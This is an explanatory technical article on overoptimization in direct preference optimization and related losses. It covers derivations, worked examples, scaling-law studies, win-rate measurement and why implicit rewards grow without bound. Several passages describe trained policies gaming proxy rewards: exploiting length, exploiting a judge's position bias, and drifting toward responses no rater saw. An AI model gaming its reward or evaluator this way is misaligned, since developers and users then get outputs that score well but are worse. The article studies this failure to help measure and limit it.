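# Overoptimization in direct preference optimization, and how reward distillation, pessimism and robust losses limit it

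## How direct alignment turns comparisons into a trained policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs neither the separate model nor the reinforcement learning. It is one of the direct alignment algorithms (DAAs), which train directly on the comparisons, using the kind of loss used to train a classifier.

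Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the optimized objective still improves while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers first measured it carefully in RLHF, where the reward model is an obvious possible cause. DPO has no such model, but the quality of its output can also decline. Understanding why requires the objective that the two methods share.

### The objective and the preference model

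In this literature a language model is a policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y. Preference training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. Suppose for the moment that some function r(x, y) scores how good each response is. RLHF then looks for the policy that maximizes

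E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the price of that drift, so a smaller β permits more of it. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging a price at all: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

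Nobody has r, of course. What developers have is a set of comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

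Ordinary RLHF uses this model to fit a reward function by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data. It then optimizes the policy against the fitted reward, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). This second stage takes more compute because the policy has to generate fresh responses throughout training.

### Deriving DPO

The RLHF objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt, divide the objective by β and flip its sign. The task is now to minimize the average, over responses sampled from π, of

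log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x, y)/β

Next, define a new policy:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimize becomes KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two policies are the same, the best policy is π_r. This is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r(x, y)/β). If one response's reward is higher than another's by β, the ratio of its probability to the other's is e (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference policy.

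As a recipe for training this is not much use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. The trick in DPO is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

which expresses a reward through the policy that is optimal for it. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) appears in both of them, so it cancels:

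r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β · { log [π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] }

Now put the model in training, π, in the place of the unknown optimum π_r. The expression in braces is then the log-ratio margin, m: how much the policy has raised the preferred response relative to the reference, minus how much it has raised the rejected one. Maximizing the likelihood of the recorded preferences means minimizing

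L_DPO = −log σ(βm)

averaged over the dataset. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference model. Nothing has to be generated.

The quantity β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the policy's implicit reward. It leaves out β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so the omission changes neither. They also prove that any reward function has an equivalent that takes the implicit form, as long as π_ref gives every response some probability.

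In the original DPO experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO. DPO achieved this with almost no tuning of β. The method spread quickly. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes offline methods, and DPO in particular, as the post-training algorithms of choice in both small academic work and larger projects such as Llama 3 and OLMo.

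### One pair worked through

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so values in the minus tens are normal even for a short answer. These four are invented:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference | −40 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −41 | −49 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | −1 | −11 |

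The margin is m = −1 − (−11) = 10. With β = 0.1, βm = 1, and the loss is −log σ(1) = 0.313. Before training, the policy equals the reference, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2 = 0.693. The loss has fallen, so the model has improved on this pair as measured by its training objective.

However, the preferred response's log-probability fell from −40 to −41, so the model is now less likely to write it by a factor of e. All the improvement came from lowering the rejected response's log-probability even more. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes, so it would be the same if the preferred response's log-probability had risen by 10 and the rejected response's had not changed.

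The gradient tells a similar story. For each pair it favours a higher log-probability for y_w and a lower one for y_l, with weight β · σ(−βm). That weight is 0.05 at the start of training and about 0.027 at the margin in the table. It shrinks as the margin grows and never reaches zero. (Both responses depend on the same parameters, which is how the preferred one can fall even though the gradient favours it.)

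### IPO, SLiC and the general form

There is nothing sacred about the logistic loss. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, point out that fitting a reward to comparisons is a binary classification problem, and that any convex loss suited to classification could do the job. The general DAA loss is therefore the average of g(βm) for some convex function g. The two best-known alternatives to DPO are identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC):

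| Method | g(βm) | Loss at βm = 0 | Loss at βm = 1 | Loss at βm = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(βm) | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 |
| IPO | (βm − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βm) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the margin in the worked example, the SLiC and IPO losses are at their minimum. A larger margin would leave the SLiC loss unchanged and raise the IPO loss, so IPO training pushes the margin back down. The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, however large it gets.

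Tang and colleagues also show that the link with RLHF still holds when the loss changes. For any g, minimizing the direct loss gives the same policy as fitting a reward model with the same g and then solving the KL-penalized objective exactly. This result applies to global optima, which a real training run may not reach.

Both alternatives looked somewhat different in their original papers, which matters to anyone copying settings. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) derives IPO from an objective that replaces the Bradley–Terry score with the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) takes that policy to be π_ref. Because a probability cannot exceed one, this reward is bounded, and the KL penalty, here with coefficient τ, still constrains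 the policy even when raters are unanimous.

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the resulting loss as (m − 1/(2τ))². The factor of one half comes from counting each comparison in both orders. The target for the margin is 1/τ with the preferred response first and 0 with the order reversed, and least squares gives the midpoint. The form in the table has the same minimum when β = 2τ, so an IPO coefficient of 0.1 means a target margin of 5 in the original version and 10 in the DAA version. The two losses also differ in overall scale. Under either convention, every pair gets the same target, however strong the underlying preference. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) describes the effect as a stronger learning signal on close comparisons and a much weaker one on obvious ones.

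SLiC has changed more from its original form. The loss in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) is max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)), which has no reference policy. A second term keeps the model near its starting point by rewarding it for assigning high probability to a chosen target answer. This avoids the need to hold a second copy of the model in memory. The version in the table drops that term and adds a reference policy.

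### Overoptimization against a reward model

Measuring true quality throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to stand in for human judgment. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimized policies from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

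They optimized against the proxy score with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed d(a − b log d) under PPO and d(a − bd) under best-of-n, where a and b are constants fitted to the setup. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats (natural-log units), and it then predicted the results at n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

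Larger proxy reward models and more preference labels both reduced overoptimization. Policy size made little difference, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The KL penalty acted much like stopping the run early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

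They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better among the labelled pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps. Under their assumptions, random noise in the proxy makes the gains smaller than the proxy score suggests but cannot by itself turn them into losses. These results come from one family of models in one synthetic setting, and they don't account for another problem, the gap between what labellers mark and what people want.

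### Why DPO might seem immune

According to Azar and colleagues, RLHF relies on two approximations. It assumes that scores for single responses can stand in for preferences between pairs, and that a reward model trained on collected responses will generalize to whatever the policy produces later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a failure of the second assumption. On Azar and colleagues' account, DPO keeps the first assumption but bypasses the second. It trains on a fixed set of responses and never uses a separate model to score new ones, so it would seem to have no proxy to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls it "puzzling" that these algorithms decline in much the same way as RLHF.

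DPO still fits a reward model, using the same Bradley–Terry loss as RLHF, but it defines the reward as β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. The policy is therefore always the exact optimum for its implicit reward under the KL-regularized objective. In RLHF, a reward error on an unusual kind of response does harm only once the policy starts producing such responses, whereas in DPO, giving such a response too high a reward already makes the policy more likely to write it. The data provide no direct evidence about responses that no rater compared. When training takes probability away from the responses in the dataset, how the network happens to generalize determines which other responses gain it.

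DPO may lose a safeguard that explicit reward models provide. Azar and colleagues observe that these models are underfitted in practice, partly because developers regularize them, and that the resulting modest rewards help keep the policy near π_ref. DPO has no separate reward-modeling stage where this underfitting could occur, and Fisch and colleagues report that its implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude.

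In the original DPO paper, win rates on dialogue fell slightly late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues asked in their closing discussion whether reward overoptimization was the cause.

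## Measuring whether a run has passed its best point

The late dip in the original DPO experiments raised the question of whether training had passed its best point. The training loss can't be used to tell, because it usually keeps falling after the model's answers have stopped improving. Finding the best point requires sampling answers at several stages of training and measuring how good they are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could use a gold reward model for this, but someone training on ordinary preference data usually has to rely on a judge, typically another language model that picks the better of two responses.

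### From checkpoints to a curve

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Save checkpoints several times within each epoch (one pass through the preference data), and most often near the start.
2. At each checkpoint, sample one response to each of several hundred prompts that training did not use. Do the same for the reference policy.
3. Estimate the KL budget, the divergence of the policy from the reference, on the same prompts.
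4. Have a judge that played no part in training compare each response with a fixed opponent, such as a human-written answer. The share of comparisons that the model wins is its win rate.
5. Plot the win rate against the square root of the KL divergence.

A plot against training steps shows when to stop a particular run. A plot against KL divergence can be used to compare runs with different losses, learning rates and values of β, because KL measures how far each policy has moved from the reference policy regardless of those settings.

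The simplest estimate of the KL divergence averages the log-ratio of policy to reference over the sampled responses. These log-ratios vary a lot from one response to the next, and some are negative even though the true divergence cannot be. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used a steadier estimate. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so one can compute the divergence between policy and reference exactly at each position of a sampled response and add up the positions:

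KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t KL( π(· | x_i, y_i,<t) ‖ π_ref(· | x_i, y_i,<t) )

Here i runs over n sampled responses, t runs over token positions, and y_i,<t is the part of the response before position t. Tang and colleagues used 256 prompts with one response each. If a summary has 40 tokens and the divergence averages 0.1 nats per token, the total is 4 nats and its square root is 2. The definition of KL printed in their paper inverts the log-ratio, which would make it negative, but the token-level formula is correct. Because the total is a sum over tokens, a policy that learns to write longer answers has a higher total KL even if its divergence per token stays the same. The samples must come from the policy's distribution at temperature 1, so a team that judges greedy outputs needs a second set of samples for the KL estimate.

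Win rates are noisy. With 256 prompts and a true win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 4.4 points if their errors are independent, so a fall from 60% to 55% is weak evidence that the model has got worse. With 2,048 prompts, the standard error of the difference shrinks to 1.6 points. Choosing the best of several checkpoints also biases its measured win rate upward. If five checkpoints are equally good, the highest of five independent measurements on 256 prompts will be about 3.6 points too high on average. So it makes sense to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its win rate on another.

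### The rise and fall in small models

Rafailov and colleagues made this kind of measurement for DPO, IPO and SLiC in their 2024 study of scaling laws. They used Pythia models, which are open research models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned every model with supervised learning on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, and then trained on 92,000 preference pairs from TL;DR. They ran each loss at seven values of β on each model size, for a total of 63 runs of one epoch each. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones in the dataset.

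For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL budget and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint typically did best after only 25% of the epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. With a batch size of 128, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, and the learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so these models did best soon after warmup ended. Each run was measured only a few times, so the true peak could be somewhat earlier or later, but anyone who saved only the final model would have missed it.

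The 1B model did worst. At the same β, it drifted much further from its reference than the larger models did, its win rates stayed low, and it began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model declined less, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. This seems to conflict with the finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that policy size made little difference. The difference may be because the policy in direct alignment is also the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models did reduce overoptimization in their experiments.

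IPO's good result may partly reflect its generally lower final KL than DPO and SLiC at a given β, since some of its runs may not have reached the KL range where the others declined. Tang and colleagues, drawing on an earlier comparison of the losses, report that IPO and DPO generally reach similar quality at the same KL. If so, much of IPO's advantage is that a given β keeps the model closer to the reference, and a DPO run with a larger β might do as well.

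Rafailov and colleagues ran each configuration once and gave no error bars, so the position of any single peak is uncertain. The overall pattern is much more certain, because it appeared across losses and model sizes, and again when they trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness.

### The same pattern in 7B and 8B models

The rise and fall also occurs in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, not only in small research models. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses written by several language models and scored by GPT-4. After every epoch, they used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to judge the model against its own starting point on the 805 open-ended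 instructions in the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then dropped substantially for all three models.

One study found the peak after a few epochs and the other after a quarter of one, but they differ in almost everything that could affect the timing, including the data, the optimizer and the learning rate. Barla and colleagues also trained only low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights amounting to roughly 1% of the model, and froze the rest. The 25% figure is therefore not a general rule, and the curve has to be measured again for each new setup.

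These curves also have gaps, since one measurement per epoch cannot show what happened within the first epoch. All runs used one random seed. DPO ran only at β = 0.1, so the experiments do not show how much a different β would have delayed the decline. The paper's main purpose is to present PEPO, a remedy that combines several policies, and DPO is the baseline it has to beat. Still, a decline this large in three separate models is unlikely to be due to chance.

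### Fitting a curve to the points

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether their win rates follow the formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to PPO, R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. (The paper writes the second constant as β, but it has nothing to do with the β in the loss.) The slope of the curve is a − b − b log d. Setting this to zero puts the peak at

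d* = exp(a/b − 1)

and the height of the peak is b·d*. The curve comes back down to zero at d = exp(a/b), which is e times d*. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the policy would have lost all its gains once its KL reached about 7.4 times the value at the peak. The formula gives zero at d = 0, whereas the reference policy already wins some comparisons, so a fit to win rates should use the gain over the reference policy's win rate.

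The formula fitted well, with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, had about the same error as the formula, and this was the form that had fitted best-of-n sampling. The data therefore support using the square root on the horizontal axis, but provide little evidence for or against the logarithm. The square root makes sense because, for small changes in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves roughly like a distance.

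The two good fits extrapolate differently. The quadratic in d returns to zero at twice d*, or four times the KL at the peak, where the logarithmic formula still predicts a substantial gain. Rafailov and colleagues fitted runs they had already measured and did not test whether the early part of a run predicts its peak. For someone deciding when to stop, the curve is a good way to smooth noisy points, but there is no evidence yet that it works as a forecast.

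### Cheaper signals, and why they fail

Sampling and judging take time, so it would be convenient to replace them with a number that training already produces. Two candidates are the loss and implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs for which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the preferred response (a positive margin m).

Neither classification accuracy nor loss shows whether a run has passed its best point. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models were better at both classifying and writing. Among models of the same size, the relationship disappeared. Loss was no better at predicting win rate, unlike in pretraining and instruction tuning, where a lower loss is usually a good sign.

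Tang and colleagues found that policies that rank responses more accurately can still write worse ones. Policies that they trained on a fixed preference dataset went from chance to between 60% and 70% accuracy on its pairs. Policies trained on their own fresh samples stayed at around 50% or slightly below, yet wrote better responses. A policy can rank both responses in a pair correctly while moving its probability to a third that is worse than either. This can lower the win rate, which depends on what the policy writes, without lowering accuracy, which depends only on how it ranks the two given responses.

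Barla and colleagues found that the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not have the best win rate, and that better win rates went with higher validation loss. This rules out early stopping on the validation loss. It is still possible to stop on measured win rates, although this only recovers the best checkpoint that the run produced. Barla and colleagues go too far when they conclude that early stopping is not an option because one cannot monitor the quality of a model's output during training. Their own evaluation of an 8B model, including generation and judging, took about 30 minutes on one GPU, and that was with PEPO, which generates more slowly than DPO. An epoch of training a single model took 3.6 hours. Judging four checkpoints per epoch would therefore add roughly two hours, or less with a smaller set of prompts.

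The average log-ratio of the preferred responses is a further number that costs almost nothing. It often falls during training, as it did in the worked example, and Rafailov and colleagues explain why that need not mean trouble. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses are approximately samples from the reference, and

average of log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

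The right-hand side is the forward KL with its sign changed. Forward KL is averaged over samples from the reference, so it grows when the policy stops producing what the reference would produce. If the policy moves away from the reference at all, the average log-ratio on these responses has to fall. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against the square root of this quantity on held-out data and got the same hump as before. Quality at first improved as the preferred responses became less likely, then got worse.

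The log-ratio thus measures drift without requiring any generation, but a fall in it does not by itself indicate overoptimization. The accuracy of the approximation also depends on where the pairs came from. In UltraFeedback, for example, other language models wrote the responses, which may differ greatly from the reference policy's own samples if it wasn't fine-tuned on them.

### Length as a diagnostic

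To measure how much of what a model had learned was really about length, Rafailov and colleagues sampled responses to held-out prompts and fitted the regression

log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = γ|y| + ε

where |y| is the length of the response and ε is the part that length does not explain. The quantity of interest is R², the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for. If R² is close to 1, the implicit reward is little more than a reward for length.

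Rafailov and colleagues fitted the regression separately for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained much more of the variance in the 1B model than in the two larger ones, and it explained more at small KL budgets for every model size. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move away from the reference, relies on the simplest features it can find. A high R² on a tightly constrained run therefore shows that the model is using length as a shortcut, but it is not evidence that the run has passed its best point.

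If length alone caused the decline, correcting for it should stop the decline. Replacing the reward r with r − c|y| in the objective that DPO shares with RLHF penalizes each token by c. Repeating the derivation of DPO then adds a term inside the sigmoid, so that βm becomes βm + c(|y_w| − |y_l|). When the preferred response is longer, its length already accounts for part of the preference, so the policy learns less from the pair.

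Rafailov and colleagues tried a length correction of this kind, proposed by Ryan Park and co-workers, on the 2.8B model. It changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and they suspect the correction may have made overoptimization worse. The corrected model did better once they adjusted the win rates for length, but it did worse than ordinary training at low KL. They take this as evidence that length is only one feature a model can exploit. Removing the reward for length leaves the implicit reward's other errors in place, and training can still amplify them.

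### The peak is not the best the data can give

Such a curve shows the best checkpoint of a run, but a different method might have produced a better policy from the same preferences. Tang and colleagues investigated this by comparing offline training, which uses a fixed set of responses, with online training. In online training, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt, a separate preference model selects the better one, and the policy learns from that pair. Both versions used the IPO loss, so the only difference was where the responses came from.

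The experiment followed the setup of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the human rater and relabelled four public datasets: summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. For the online policies, a smaller preference model with 770 million parameters learned from the same labels and then picked the preferred responses. The policies in the main experiments also had 770 million parameters. Each policy was scored by its win rate over 2,048 prompts against a privileged opponent, a policy trained online with the 11-billion-parameter model.

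Both online and offline training showed the rise and fall, but at the same KL the online policies generally won more often. Their peaks were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest gaps on summarization and helpfulness. Tuning does not explain the difference, since the online policies used one fixed configuration, while the offline results pool runs with various learning rates, values of β and training lengths. Online training also had no extra information about preferences, because its preference model was trained on the same labelled pairs.

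Online training sees a far greater variety of responses than offline training, but this better coverage doesn't seem to fully explain its advantage. Tang and colleagues tested this by saving every pair from an online run and training an offline policy on them. In the original order, this reproduced the online run almost exactly, as it should. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where the offline policy came much closer to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm. It seems to matter that the policy gets each pair at about the time when it might have written those responses itself.

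Better responses did not help either. Offline training on pairs written by the much stronger final online policy produced models only slightly better than the starting point. Having at least one response in each pair come from the starting policy did help. Larger policies, of up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. A loss that imitates the preferred response left the gap in place on most of the datasets, although with that loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

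If a run peaks early and at low quality, this suggests checking the data before the stopping rule. Pairs sampled from the model about to be trained are likely to help more than polished answers from a stronger model, and periodically collecting new pairs from the improved policy gives some of the benefit of online training. The experiments used older T5 models and tested policies on prompts from the training data, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current systems. They also show that KL alone is a poor guide to quality, because two policies at the same distance from the reference can differ a lot in quality and no fixed KL value marks the point of decline.

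### How far to trust the judge

All of these curves treat a model's verdict as true quality. The three studies made different choices about whose verdict to use:

| | Source of the training labels | Judge | Opponent | Prompts | Standard error near a 50% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Human raters | GPT-4 Turbo | Human-written summary | 256 | 3.1 points |
| Tang and colleagues | 11B preference model | The same 11B model | Policy trained online with that model | 2,048 | 1.1 points |
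| Barla and colleagues | GPT-4 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | The model before preference training | 805 | 1.8 points |

When the judge and the labellers differ, a falling win rate may mean that the policy has started to produce responses the labellers would dislike, which is overoptimization. It may also mean that the policy has become better at pleasing the labellers in ways the judge doesn't value. The first and third studies cannot fully distinguish these explanations. Tang and colleagues can, because the same model supplied their labels and did the judging, and they found the same rise and fall. However, their design doesn't show that the 11B model's judgments match people's.

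Using the labeller as the judge is also risky outside a controlled experiment. If GPT-4 supplied the labels and is biased toward long or confident answers, the policy will learn to produce them, and GPT-4 will then score them highly as the judge. The win rate could keep rising while people liked the answers less. A judge that was not used in training, preferably from a different model family, reduces this risk, although it may share the same biases.

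Judges may also be least reliable at high KL, where they matter most. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the smaller preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the responses that the model had been trained on. Any judge with limited training data could have the same problem with unusual responses, which a policy produces more often at high KL. If the judge scores these responses too highly, the real decline starts earlier or is larger than the curve shows.

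Some known biases have simple fixes. Preference models can favour whichever response comes first. Tang and colleagues randomized the order in training, but found that online training easily exploited the bias that remained. They corrected for it by scoring each pair in both orders and taking the difference. Let r(A, B) be the model's probability that A is better when A comes first. If r(A, B) = 0.60 and r(B, A) = 0.55, each response wins when it comes first, but the difference of 0.05 favours A. Rafailov and colleagues instead put the two summaries in random order, which removes the bias from the average but adds some noise.

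Length is harder to correct for, because sometimes the longer answer is better. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the length-corrected model looked better or worse than ordinary DPO depending on whether they adjusted the win rate for length, so it is worth plotting both the adjusted and unadjusted win rates. The choice of opponent also matters. If a model already beats its opponent 95% of the time, its win rate can't rise much further, and it may barely fall when the model gets moderately worse.

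People may not agree with the judge about which checkpoint is better, but checking this does not require human labels for the whole run. Raters can compare the checkpoint at the apparent peak with a later one, on the same prompts and without knowing which is which. If they prefer the later checkpoint, the apparent peak is an artifact of the judge's scoring.

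## Why the implicit reward runs away

Two properties of the training objective explain much of why a DPO run starts to get worse. First, the loss has no finite optimum on typical preference data, so training keeps raising the log-ratio margin m for as long as it runs. Second, the loss depends only on differences between compared responses, so the policy can move probability to responses that no rater has seen.

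### No finite optimum

Suppose ten raters compare the same two responses and seven prefer the first. DPO's average loss over these ten labels is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.7, which means βm = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85. With β = 0.1, the best margin m is about 8.5. Beyond that point, the loss on the three dissenting labels rises by more than the loss on the other seven falls. If only one rater had compared the responses, the observed preference rate would be 100%. No finite m makes σ(βm) equal to 1, so the loss, −log σ(βm), would keep falling as m increased.

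Most preference data resemble the single-rater case. Fisch and colleagues note that datasets usually have one label per pair, or a few at most, while the policy may have billions of parameters. They prove the result for an idealized policy that has a separate parameter for every response and is trained on pairs that share no responses. The pairs then don't affect each other, and the loss approaches its minimum of zero only as every margin goes to infinity. This holds for any β above zero, because β affects only how fast the margins grow.

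The result also holds when pairs share responses, as long as the labels contain no cycle (such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A). One can then rank all the responses to a prompt and widen the gaps between their implicit rewards without limit, so the loss again approaches zero.

Fisch and colleagues also work out what the policies at this limit have in common. They give every rejected response a probability of zero and every preferred response a probability above zero, however small. Here are two invented policies for a prompt whose two labelled responses are equally likely under the reference policy:

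| | Preferred response | Rejected response | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.5 |
| Policy B | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.999999 |

Under both policies, the preferred response is 10¹² times as likely as the rejected one. Both therefore have a margin of 27.6 and, with β = 0.1, a loss of 0.061, even though policy B almost never generates the preferred response.

The proof shows that the loss permits policies like B, not that training produces them. Training the idealized policy would never produce one, because each gradient step would raise the preferred response's score (the number that the softmax function turns into a probability), lower the rejected response's score, and leave all other scores unchanged. The preferred response would therefore keep becoming more likely relative to every response outside the data. Training can get from the reference policy to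 something like B only when responses share parameters, as they do in a neural network.

An infinite margin has to come mainly from the rejected response. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a preferred response with a log-probability of −40 under the reference can have a log-ratio of at most 40. The rejected response's log-ratio has no lower limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly argues that training can optimize the objective by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, whatever happens to the preferred one.

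Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, make a stronger claim about the same imbalance. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to that probability grows without limit, while the derivative with respect to the preferred response's probability shrinks to zero. They conclude that late in training DPO does little except suppress rejected responses. However, the two derivatives are always equal in size when taken with respect to log-probabilities, so the calculation alone doesn't show that training has stopped acting on preferred responses.

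When the optimum is unbounded, the mean βm in the training logs keeps rising after implicit-reward accuracy has stopped improving, mostly because the rejected responses become less likely. As margins grow in magnitude, misranked held-out pairs add more to the loss, so validation loss can rise while accuracy stays flat. A pair with βm = −5 adds about 5 to the summed loss, compared with 0.69 for a pair with βm = 0.

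The DPO loss has no minimum at a finite margin, but this can't fully explain overoptimization. The SLiC and IPO losses do have one, and the win rates of most of the Pythia models trained with them also rose and then fell within a single epoch.

### What the comparisons leave undetermined

Rafailov and colleagues describe the problem with a matrix Q. For a given prompt, the vector f contains the policy's log-ratio for every possible response. Each row of Q represents one comparison, with +1 in the column of the preferred response, −1 in the column of the rejected one, and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a row by f gives the margin m for that pair, and the loss depends on f only through the product Qf. Adding any vector u with Qu = 0 to f therefore leaves the loss unchanged. These vectors form the null space of Q.

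Their smallest example has three possible responses. One rater prefers y₁ to y₂, another prefers y₂ to y₁, and nobody has seen y₃:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ over y₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| y₂ over y₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two margins are f₁ − f₂ and f₂ − f₁. The DPO loss is lowest when both are zero, so if the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the trained policy must too. Every policy of the form (p, p, 1 − 2p) with 0 < p ≤ 0.5 meets this condition, including (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and (0, 0, 1) is an optimum in the limit as p approaches zero. The total loss is 2 log 2 = 1.386 for all of these policies, whether they write only responses that raters have judged or almost never write one.

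The same freedom exists in any preference dataset. Every row of Q adds up to zero, so adding the same amount to the log-ratios of all the compared responses to a prompt never changes a margin. The columns for responses outside the data contain only zeros, so those responses can gain whatever probability the compared ones lose. Rafailov and colleagues state a general version of the result, which requires the null space to include a direction made up of compared responses. This condition always holds because the rows add up to zero, though Rafailov and colleagues treat it as the harder one to satisfy and use conflicting labels to do so. The result also requires DPO to have a finite optimum, which the conflicting labels provide.

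There are also far more responses outside the data than inside it. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁸⁸ possible responses of 40 tokens, while the TL;DR experiments used 92,000 pairs.

This freedom remains even when the loss has a finite target. With β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 10. Log-ratios of 5 and −5 achieve it, as do −1 and −11 (the values in the first worked example) and −50 and −60. The KL penalty in the objective from which these losses derive would distinguish such policies because it covers every response the policy might write, whereas the losses evaluate only the two responses in each pair.

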